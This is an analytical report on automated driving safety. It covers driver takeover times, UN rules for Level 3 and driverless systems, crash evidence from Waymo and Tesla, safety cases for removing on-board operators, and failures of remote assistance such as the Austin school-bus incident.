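Drivers can take back control quickly and still drive poorly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013). With the shorter warning, people decided and acted sooner but generally drove worse. The shorter warning would have seemed better if only reaction time had been measured.

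Good driving takes much longer to return. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over. For *Driver Visual Attention before and after Take-Over Requests* (2022), Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten studied 30 participants on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself. When asked to take over, the participants tended to look at the instrument panel instead of the road, and they needed more than 15 seconds to look ahead as much as they did in ordinary driving.

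| Time after the demand | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds: average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' review | 45 m | 98 m |
| 6.1 seconds: median after reading, Eriksson and Stanton | 101 m | 219 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| 15 seconds: attention to the road still below normal, Pipkorn and colleagues | 250 m | 542 m |
| 40 seconds: upper figure for steady steering, Merat and colleagues | 667 m | 1,444 m |

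Ten seconds is therefore plenty of time to get hands on the wheel but little time to return to driving normally. On a straight, empty motorway, the woman can get her bearings while holding her lane. But at the roadworks, she may have to merge within a few hundred metres, when she has barely begun to check her mirrors.

How well a person takes over also depends on what they were doing beforehand. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) reviews earlier research and concludes that other activities make takeovers worse because people lose track of the traffic. It adds that people would probably do them even if they were illegal, since many already use phones while driving manually. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, used a BMW to study takeover requests together with mode confusion, in which a person misjudges whether they or the car is driving. A confused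 person may respond promptly to a request and then let go of the wheel, or may never realise that the car has stopped driving.

Simulator studies differ from everyday driving in ways that mostly make their results look better. Participants usually know that a takeover is coming, since that is why they were invited. They may face several in an hour, while an owner might go weeks without having to take over, and Zhang and colleagues found that even one earlier takeover makes people faster. Simulator sessions also rarely include someone who has dozed off after a long working day. However, some participants may react more slowly than they would on a road because they are in no real danger.

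For safety, the slow responses matter more than the average. If a fleet of cars issued 10,000 transition demands a day and a hypothetical 1% of users took longer than the time allowed, cars would have to stop by themselves 100 times a day. A trial with 30 people could not establish a failure rate that low. Even if all 30 responded in time, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 people, all responding in time.

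### Why a sudden obstacle cannot be the user's job

Suppose a crate falls from a lorry 110 metres in front of a car travelling at 130 km/h. The car will reach it in about three seconds. If the ADS called on a fallback user who took the average 2.7 seconds, the car would have about 12 metres left when she braked. Braking at 8 m/s², hard braking on a dry road, it would strike the crate at about 120 km/h. If the ADS itself braked equally hard after half a second, the car would stop about 10 metres short of the crate.

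The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which authorities in Europe and Japan use to approve Level 3 motorway systems, therefore leaves such cases to the system. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. It must also detect the risk from an obstacle that appears suddenly and act to reduce that risk. If avoiding a collision requires braking harder than 5 m/s², the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking fully if necessary.

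The rule for vehicles that cut in shows how little time is involved. The system has to avoid a slower vehicle moving into its lane at a steady speed if the time to collision, measured when that vehicle's front tyre is 30 cm over the line, is longer than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The fraction is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² would just remove that difference, and the remaining 0.35 seconds in effect gives the system time to react. For a vehicle that is 36 km/h slower (10 m/s), the threshold is 1.2 seconds and the gap is about 12 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Hardly any fallback user could go from an email to the brake in that time.

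Outside specified situations, Regulation 157 requires the ADS to avoid collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could, but not to avoid every collision. The regulation also lists a load falling from a lorry among the events that may call for a transition demand. The ADS can meet both requirements by first responding to the load and then asking the user to take over if it cannot continue.

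### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

Regulation 157 applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Its original version capped speed at 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h, if nobody responds, the car must be able to change lanes by itself while coming to a stop.

A transition demand must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration. Within four seconds it must intensify and, if the car is moving, include vibration. Entertainment on the car's own screens must stop as soon as the demand begins, but the car cannot stop entertainment on a phone. The ADS keeps driving in the meantime. If the user doesn't take over, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which stops the car with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, unless there has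 been a severe failure.

The car thus begins to stop by itself after ten seconds at the earliest. The system should then aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, braking adds at least 163 metres to the 361 covered in those ten seconds, for a total of about 524 metres. From 60 km/h, the total is about 201 metres.

For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway section, the ADS must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if the user never responds. At 130 km/h, this is at least half a kilometre before the exit. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the ADS must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. If its sensors detect roadworks 250 metres ahead, the car will reach them in seven seconds at 130 km/h. The ADS itself must then slow down or stop for the blocked lane, whatever the user is doing.

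After a severe failure, such as power loss or brake failure, the fallback user does not get even the ten seconds. The ADS may begin stopping at once and may no longer be able to meet Regulation 157's other requirements. The fallback user is least prepared in the situation where they are needed most. The regulation still requires the system to aim for a safe handover, but cannot guarantee one.

The system also has to check that somebody is there to respond. If the user leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, it must issue a transition demand. It must also have detected at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the user is awake and able to drive, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. Otherwise it gives a warning, followed by a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later.

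If a user fell asleep right after giving the last of these signs, 30 seconds could pass before the warning, 15 more before the demand, and at least another 10 before the car began to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel nearly two kilometres in those 55 seconds. This delay is tolerable only because the ADS can drive safely throughout. The check shows that someone could probably respond to a demand, but it would be far too slow to protect a car whose user might have to take over at any moment.

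Before the system hands over control, it must confirm that the user is holding the steering wheel and is attentive. Users count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task. This check guards against an accidental handover, but it can't show that the user has understood why the system requested a takeover.

### The fallback user in the UN rules of 2026

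In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel regulations, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, and cover cars with and without a fallback user. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a 30 July notice from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting countries object within six months.

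The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case than on fixed tests. Regulation 157 specifies ten seconds, but proposals to amend the new rules refer to "the time available" for the transition, so a manufacturer has to justify a time that suits its system and roads. This makes sense given the takeover evidence, because the right time depends on speed, what the ADS can handle alone and what the user has been doing. However, it is harder for an approval authority to judge that justification than to check compliance with a fixed time.

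Before handing over control, the ADS must establish that the user is "suitably engaged". One criterion is that the user has been looking at "the driving task relevant area". GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises UN working papers on vehicle rules, describes a spring 2026 proposal for the accompanying guidance that divides this area into zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at one zone may be enough for some systems and situations, but others may require several.

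Counting glances at the instrument display looks like a weakness. Pipkorn and colleagues' participants looked at the instrument panel when asked to take back control, just when they most needed to see the road. Such a glance might show only that the alert had caught the person's attention. Requiring a look through the windscreen as well would provide better evidence, though Victor and colleagues' test-track drivers showed that a person can look straight at a hazard and still not act.

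The guidance on testing has a similar gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed that test users should reflect the range of people likely to use the system and should not all be engineers. It also encouraged manufacturers to justify how many users they tested. But in the passage on what counts as sufficient testing of the fallback response, the Commission's revision removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. The guidance creates no new obligations, so an authority that wants evidence on the slowest 1% of users will have to ask for it.

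*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if the user does not respond. In draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, that condition is a full stop with the parking brake on and possibly the hazard lights. The adopted text may be less clear on this point than AUTOCRYPT's summary suggests. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed an explicit requirement to end the handover and stop the vehicle if the user is not suitably engaged when time runs out. If the user had asked to take over and then failed to do so, the ADS could continue driving.

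This was one of several changes they proposed, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also summarises. Many of them would restore protections that Regulation 157 already specifies.

| Part of the handover | Regulation 157 | Proposed in October 2026 for the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Visual signal plus sound or vibration, stronger within 4 seconds | Several types of signal until the handover ends, stronger if the user is slow to re-engage |
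| Entertainment on the car's screens | Stops when the demand begins | Stops when the handover begins |
| Evidence that the user is ready | Hands on the wheel, and gaze or head towards the driving task | Able to reach the controls, gaze on the relevant areas, and an appropriate response to the transfer |
| Letting go of the controls | The user must be steering or holding the wheel | The ADS reduces its control gradually and can take it back if the car becomes unsafe |
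| No response | The car begins to stop, normally after at least 10 seconds | The car stops when the available time runs out |

The gradual release seems the most useful of these proposals, because drivers remain unsteady well after they take the wheel and it would let the ADS support them through part of that period. Requiring an appropriate response also improves on checking gaze and hands, since it tests what the person does. These were still proposals in October, and the working group had only begun planning its next phase of work.

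Users also have to know what their job is, and published descriptions of it can be wrong. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, wrote in an article on Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system that German law lets a driver read emails but still requires them to monitor the driving for errors. The law actually requires the driver to stay receptive and to take over on request or when something is obviously wrong. A reader who believed the article would think a Level 3 car needed a supervising driver. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls for the fallback user's role to be transparent and the same across different sets of rules.

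### Level 3 cars on the market

Few people have been fallback users, because manufacturers have sold few Level 3 vehicles, and the systems work only under narrow conditions. Audi announced a Level 3 system for its A8 saloon in 2017 but dropped it in 2020 without activating it for customers, citing the lack of a legal framework.

| Manufacturer | Where and when | Top speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
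| Honda, Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan, 2021 | 50 km/h | Honda leased out 100 Legend saloons and ended production of the model by the end of 2021 |
| Mercedes-Benz, Drive Pilot | Germany, 2022; later California and Nevada | 60 km/h, then 95 km/h in Germany | Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class in January 2026 |
| BMW, Personal Pilot L3 | Germany, 2024 | 60 km/h | Press reports in early 2026 said BMW would drop it from the revised 7 Series |
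| Changan and BAIC's Arcfox | China, December 2025 | 50 km/h and 80 km/h | The government permitted one model from each on designated roads, run by fleet companies and not private owners |

Mercedes reportedly made its decision because of weak demand and high costs, and BMW's reported reasons were similar. Reuters reported that Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 because of costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. None of these manufacturers gave slow takeovers as the reason. A Level 3 system limited to 60 km/h is useful mainly in traffic jams, and it needs extra sensors and backup brakes and steering to keep driving until the user responds. Buyers were paying several thousand euros for free time on a small part of their journeys.

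Low speeds make the handover easier. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds, and if it stops in a traffic jam, the vehicles around it are already moving slowly. Years of use at low speeds without serious trouble would therefore be weak evidence that handovers are safe at 130 km/h.

Mercedes has instead turned to a Level 2 system that also works in cities. The choice makes commercial sense because the system costs less and covers far more of a typical journey, but the driver has to supervise again.

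## What evidence justifies removing the person from the vehicle

Unlike a Level 3 car, a driverless taxi can't pass a problem to someone in the driver's seat, even someone who needs ten seconds to deal with it. Before a company removes the safety operator, an assessor has to be satisfied that the ADS drives well enough alone and that something else will cover the rest of the operator's job.

### The competent and careful driver

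Under the UN rules of 2026, an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This imaginary driver is sober, awake and watching the road, and slows down where a parked van might hide a child. But they can't see through the van or brake instantly, so the standard allows some crashes.

Matching the average driver would be easier, because average crash rates include people who are drunk, exhausted or on the phone. Suppose such people drive 10% of all miles and crash six times as often per mile as everyone else. Everyone else would then crash at two-thirds of the average rate, and an ADS that only matched the average would crash 50% more often than they do. The real figures are unknown because nobody records how many miles people drive while distracted.

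The standard also covers how the vehicle drives. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. A careful driver would not do that, but crash statistics don't include it unless it causes a crash.

The UN's draft guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they define this driver and apply the definition, allowing for national differences. Under a British proposal of May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer could take one of two broad approaches. It could compare the ADS with a reference driver, such as a computer model or data on real drivers, or it could set out how a careful driver behaves and show that the ADS behaves that way. Another proposal for the guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers combine approaches and would not presume that any of them is better. The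 UN working party expected a restructured draft in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

This freedom lets a manufacturer choose the driver its system is compared with, and the choice matters. UN Regulation 157, the Level 3 motorway rule, contains two computer models of a careful driver. The simpler one takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Researchers ran both models through 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in, and the models performed rather differently from the drivers involved. The simpler model does nothing until the danger is clear and then brakes fully, whereas a good driver has often started slowing down by then.

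Behaviour tests can expose a bad system before it has driven many miles. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 ADS, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Commercial taxi services use other software, so the result has little bearing on them. A pass would have been weaker evidence than this failure, because a system could have all 14 competencies and still fail in a situation the testers had not thought of.

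### How many miles it takes

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself on deaths alone. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when

n = 3.0 / r

The United States then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. With that rate as the benchmark, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than the average driver. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

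Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's cars now drive about 50 million miles a quarter, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). At that pace, they would cover the same distance in less than a year and a half.

Injury crashes provide evidence much sooner because they are more common. The table applies the same formula to the human crash rates that Waymo uses for comparison.

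| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the first counts deaths on all American roads, while the others count vehicles in crashes on city streets. Drawing conclusions about deaths from common crashes also assumes that whatever prevents common crashes prevents fatal ones. That assumption would be false for an ADS that never runs into the car in front but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at night.

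New software also weakens the old evidence, because an earlier version drove those miles. Waymo pools data from its releases and says that splitting them up would leave too few miles to analyse. Suppose one release drives 30 million miles before another replaces it. The release would have about six serious-injury crashes at the human rate and about 0.3 at Waymo's past rate. If it were three times as dangerous as its predecessors, it would have about one, which would be indistinguishable from bad luck. Injury crashes of all kinds would rise from about 20 to about 60, which would be easy to notice. Mileage can therefore show that a release drives worse in general, but it is nearly useless for finding a new fault that causes only rare, severe crashes. For such faults, the assessor has to rely on tests done before the release and on an argument about what the change affects.

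### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
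|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson limits on Waymo's count and treat the human rate as known. They allow for chance but not for errors in the comparison. For example, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it raises the human rate. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

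Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It also cannot use the calculation for a fleet with no deaths, because in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo taxi, killing someone in another car.

The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against an expected 404. They had 7 with pedestrians, against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, against 65. The weakest result is for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, Waymo's car was probably the one in front. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless vehicles from several companies and found that these vehicles were struck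 about eight times as often as they struck someone else.

The best independent check comes from IIHS, the insurers' research body that was unconvinced by partial automation. Waymo and other companies must report crashes to NHTSA, including many that a human driver wouldn't report to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They found 64 for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of about 60% to 76% by the same method as in the table.

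Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin its rate was 4% above the human one, but it had driven only about 555,000 miles there, as Collision Repair Mag noted. At the overall human rate, a driver would have about two crashes in that distance, so one more or one fewer would greatly change the result.

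San Francisco is more puzzling, since Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. Part of the gap arises because IIHS counted crashes without injuries, and part probably comes from the benchmark. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its taxis drive most. In San Francisco, those are busy streets with high crash rates. Waymo's method is fairer in principle, but the choice between reasonable benchmarks can change the result considerably.

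### What critics say about the comparison

According to Infobae, some critics warn that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. But as Waymo points out, automatic braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes, so it cannot explain a 96% reduction in crashes at junctions. Waymo also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

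That comparison accounts for old cars but not for bad drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how far they drive. To match Waymo's record, these drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average. That seems unlikely, though the data can't rule it out.

An empty taxi also has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that people were hurt in 28% of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of comparable human ones. When the driverless vehicle had someone on board, people were hurt in 44% of these crashes, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a strong point, because it means violent crashes fell too. But the injury figures still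 partly reflect empty seats rather than better driving.

The record also covers only some kinds of driving. The cars use urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo and IIHS both excluded motorways from their comparisons, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. An assessor could reasonably use the record to support driverless taxis in another warm city with similar streets, but it would be nearly irrelevant to a lorry on a motorway in winter.

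Waymo counts its own miles and writes the narratives of its own crashes, so nobody outside the company can check everything. Jang used a language model to classify crash narratives from Waymo and other companies, then compared the results with the tick-box data on the same forms. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage showed that the ADS vehicle had struck the other, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the narrative alone. In 46% of the crashes where the form named a police force, the narrative didn't mention the police and the crash seemed too minor to report. Teoh and colleagues also relied mainly on narratives, so their count of 64 crashes may be too low. Even if the true number were double, Waymo's crash rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

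According to Infobae, Carnegie Mellon safety researcher Koopman argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down rare failures. He is right that an average can hide a serious fault, as the school buses show. But the IIHS result makes it hard to dismiss the overall reduction as a result of how Waymo counts. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for such a study, so its record is not evidence about other companies' cars.

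### A collision outside a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), published by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The girl got out of the last of five queuing cars, moved quickly between it and the car in front, and crossed into the taxi's path. The taxi had been travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but it had been 15 mph about 40 feet earlier. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

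Waymo said the taxi had slowed to about 6 mph before it hit the child (The Verge Today, 2026). In a blog post that month, the company used its own peer-reviewed model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the difference could greatly affect how badly a child is hurt.

The claim concerns only how soon a modelled driver would have braked in the taxi's position and at its speed. If both brake hard, at 8 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph comes from braking about two metres earlier, or a quarter of a second at 17 mph. The result therefore depends heavily on the reaction time in the model.

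It also leaves open whether a careful driver would have been travelling at 17 mph. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. For the taxi, it fell from 17² to 6², a drop of 253, or about 15.9². A car braking equally hard from the same point at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching her. The taxi was well below the limit, and many people speed up when a slower zone ends. But a careful driver expects a child to appear near a row of cars outside a school at half past eight in the morning.

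Waymo's comparison suggests that its car reacted quickly. It does not show that the car met the competent and careful standard, which also covers how a driver approaches a hazard that hasn't appeared yet. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

### What a safety operator adds

Safety operators prevent some crashes, and Waymo has estimated how many. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators at the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise. There were 18 actual contacts, most of them minor, and the simulations predicted another 29 without the operator. On these figures, removing the operators would have more than doubled the number of contacts. The software has changed a great deal since then, but this is still the right method to use before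 removing the operator.

On its own, the crash record of a test fleet shows only how well the car and the operator perform together. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated test cars with safety drivers in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers. That is reassuring about the tests, but it doesn't show how often the cars would have crashed without the safety drivers.

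The number of interventions depends on how many dangerous mistakes the ADS makes and what share of them the operator catches. Companies sometimes offer a fall in this number as evidence that the operator is no longer needed, but it could also fall because the operator is catching a smaller share. Five interventions in 50,000 miles could mean that the ADS made five mistakes and the operator caught them all, or that it made 20 and the operator, bored or looking at a phone, missed 15 that happened to do no harm. The employer's instructions also affect the number, since an operator told to avoid interrupting trips may wait longer before stepping in.

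An assessor can tell these cases apart by looking for mistakes nobody corrected. Engineers can search the driving logs for near misses in which the operator didn't intervene, review footage of the operators' eyes and hands, and stage faults on a closed track to see how many the operators catch. If a company can show only the number of interventions, the assessor should give that number little weight.

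Operators also help after a crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A person on board would very probably have known she was under the car.

### Removing people in stages

Companies usually take people out of their vehicles gradually. Tesla's taxi service, which uses a version of the company's driver-assistance software, has gone through most of the stages in public, though not neatly in order.

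| Stage | What the person can still do | Tesla's service |
|---|---|---|
| Two people on board | One watches the road and can drive; the other watches the screens and takes notes | Not part of the public service |
| One person in the driver's seat | Steer and brake | San Francisco Bay Area from July 2025; motorway trips in Austin from September 2025 |
| A monitor in the passenger seat | Stop the car, but not steer it | Austin from 22 June 2025 |
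| A following car | Watch from behind and reach the scene quickly | Observers filmed such cars in Austin in January 2026 |
| Nobody in or behind the car | Help from a distance only | Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin without a monitor on 22 January 2026, in a few cars at first |

Each stage removes a different protection. Going from two people to one removes the colleague who would notice that the operator had stopped watching. Uber made that change in autumn 2017, a few months before the fatal crash in Tempe, in which the lone operator was watching a video. A monitor in the passenger seat can end a trip that is going wrong but can't swerve when braking is the wrong response. A monitor in a following car can give the company some information and respond faster to trouble, by shielding a stranded taxi from traffic and helping its passengers. But that monitor will usually see a mistake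 too late to prevent the crash, and so gives passengers very little protection while the taxi is moving.

Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving its Austin taxis to NHTSA by mid-January 2026. The press estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles by then, or about one crash every 57,000 miles. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true average could be anywhere from about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash.

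Tesla's crash rate is not comparable to the human rate in the IIHS study, about one police-reported crash every 246,000 miles. Only 22% of the Level 4 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined seemed serious enough for a person to report. If the same were true of Tesla's crashes, its rate would fall close to the human one. The share is probably higher for Tesla, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the slightest contacts in June 2025. Tesla had withheld its crash narratives as confidential, so nobody outside the company could sort its crashes as IIHS did Waymo's.

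More importantly, nearly all those miles had a monitor on board. The 14 crashes are the ones the monitors did not prevent, and Tesla had not published how many crashes they did prevent. These figures therefore don't show whether removing the monitors was justified or reckless. To justify it, Tesla would need to report miles and crashes separately for each stage and estimate how many crashes its monitors prevented.

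### What the safety case must argue

Under the UN rules, the manufacturer brings this evidence together in a safety case, a document that sets out claims about the system, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. The safety case must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The rules set no numerical performance thresholds, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft that a UN working party approved in January 2026. Manufacturers must support their claims with track tests, road tests and simulations, and show that the simulations are credible. They must also have a safety management system, undergo regular audits and monitor their vehicles in service. In a proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, each safety case should fit the particular system and its operational design domain, and authorities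 should assess it on its own merits.

Many of the safety arguments can rely on an operator on board to intervene when the automated system can't handle a situation. Each of those arguments needs something to replace that intervention before the operator is removed.

| What the operator did | What the case must now claim | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected driving mistakes | The ADS makes few enough dangerous mistakes when nobody corrects it | Simulated outcomes of past interventions; behaviour tests; crash rates |
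| Noticed fog, floods or confusing roadworks | The ADS recognises the limits of its design domain and stops in time | Tests just inside and just outside those limits |
| Took over after a fault | Backup brakes, steering and power bring the car to a minimal risk condition | Disabling components on a test track, at speed and in traffic |
| Checked on people after a crash | The car detects any contact and does not move while someone may be underneath | Tests with dummies; drills with remote staff |
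| Dealt with passengers, police and fire crews | Someone can speak to them and get the car out of the way, even if the data link fails | Exercises with the emergency services |

To support the claim about people underneath the car, the manufacturer might argue that the sensors register every collision and that the software then keeps the car still until a person has checked the scene. Track tests with dummies would support this argument. The assessor should then look for a way the claim could be false even if every test succeeded. Cruise's car did register its collision, but classified it as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over. A test programme that checked only whether the car had detected the collision would have missed this fault.

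Crash statistics can support the claim about driving mistakes but are little help with the others. Waymo says its public crash data do not establish that its cars are safe enough. It says it makes that judgment in a safety case before each release and uses the data as a check afterwards.

The case should also specify when the company would put an operator back in the car. The company could commit to doing so if injury crashes passed a stated rate, if a taxi broke a rule that protects children, or if a new release failed a test that its predecessor had passed. It can set these conditions more honestly before launch, when it does not yet have thousands of driverless taxis earning money.

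## What remote assistants do and how their help fails

When a driverless taxi has no safety operator on board, the people who can still affect its driving work in an office, sometimes in another country. Most are remote assistants, who answer questions from the ADS while it keeps driving. Companies describe this work as giving advice. In January 2026, a remote assistant's advice led a Waymo taxi to pass a school bus that was picking up children.

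### One request from start to finish

Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a delivery van in a narrow street. It can pass only by crossing the centre line, and the ADS cannot determine whether the van has parked or is waiting to turn. The taxi stops and sends compressed camera images over the mobile network to a control centre, along with a question or a proposed route.

Software at the control centre unpacks the images and shows them to an assistant, perhaps marking the objects the ADS has detected. The assistant clicks an answer, approves the route, or marks a few points on the road that the software joins into a path. The reply goes back to the taxi. Shi and colleagues explain that the ADS is still driving, so it can replan or reject the reply. Assistants can also step in without a request, for example by deactivating a vehicle that has developed a fault.

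| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The ADS recognises that it needs help | It misjudges the scene and never asks, or acts before the answer arrives |
| The vehicle sends images and a question | The images blur or leave out what matters; the question is ambiguous |
| A person answers | They misread the scene or don't know the local rule |
| The answer travels back | The scene has changed by the time it arrives, or the link fails |
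| The ADS checks the answer and acts | It accepts a wrong answer, or refuses a right one and blocks the road |

Even an excellent assistant cannot help if the process fails before they can respond. Koopman points out that the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 had sent its operations centre a crash alert but began to pull over without waiting for a reply.

A remote driver would instead take over the steering and pedals. The ADS would normally request this when the taxi got stuck, and would resume driving once the taxi was past the problem. This avoids reducing a complicated scene to a question and a menu of answers. But losing the connection for a second, which an assistant helping a stationary taxi may hardly notice, leaves a remotely driven vehicle moving with no one in control.

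### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, hinged signs on the driver's side, were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. These details are from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which draws on video of the incident.

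An empty Waymo taxi approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi sent remote assistance a prompt that read "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the taxi's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus without a crash.

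The ADS had stopped, as a careful driver would, before it requested help. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, but the taxi did so only after a remote agent answered that the bus's signals were not active. The agent had no steering wheel or brake pedal and, under SAE International's definitions, was not driving. But the job is safety-critical because the agent's answer led a stopped vehicle to proceed.

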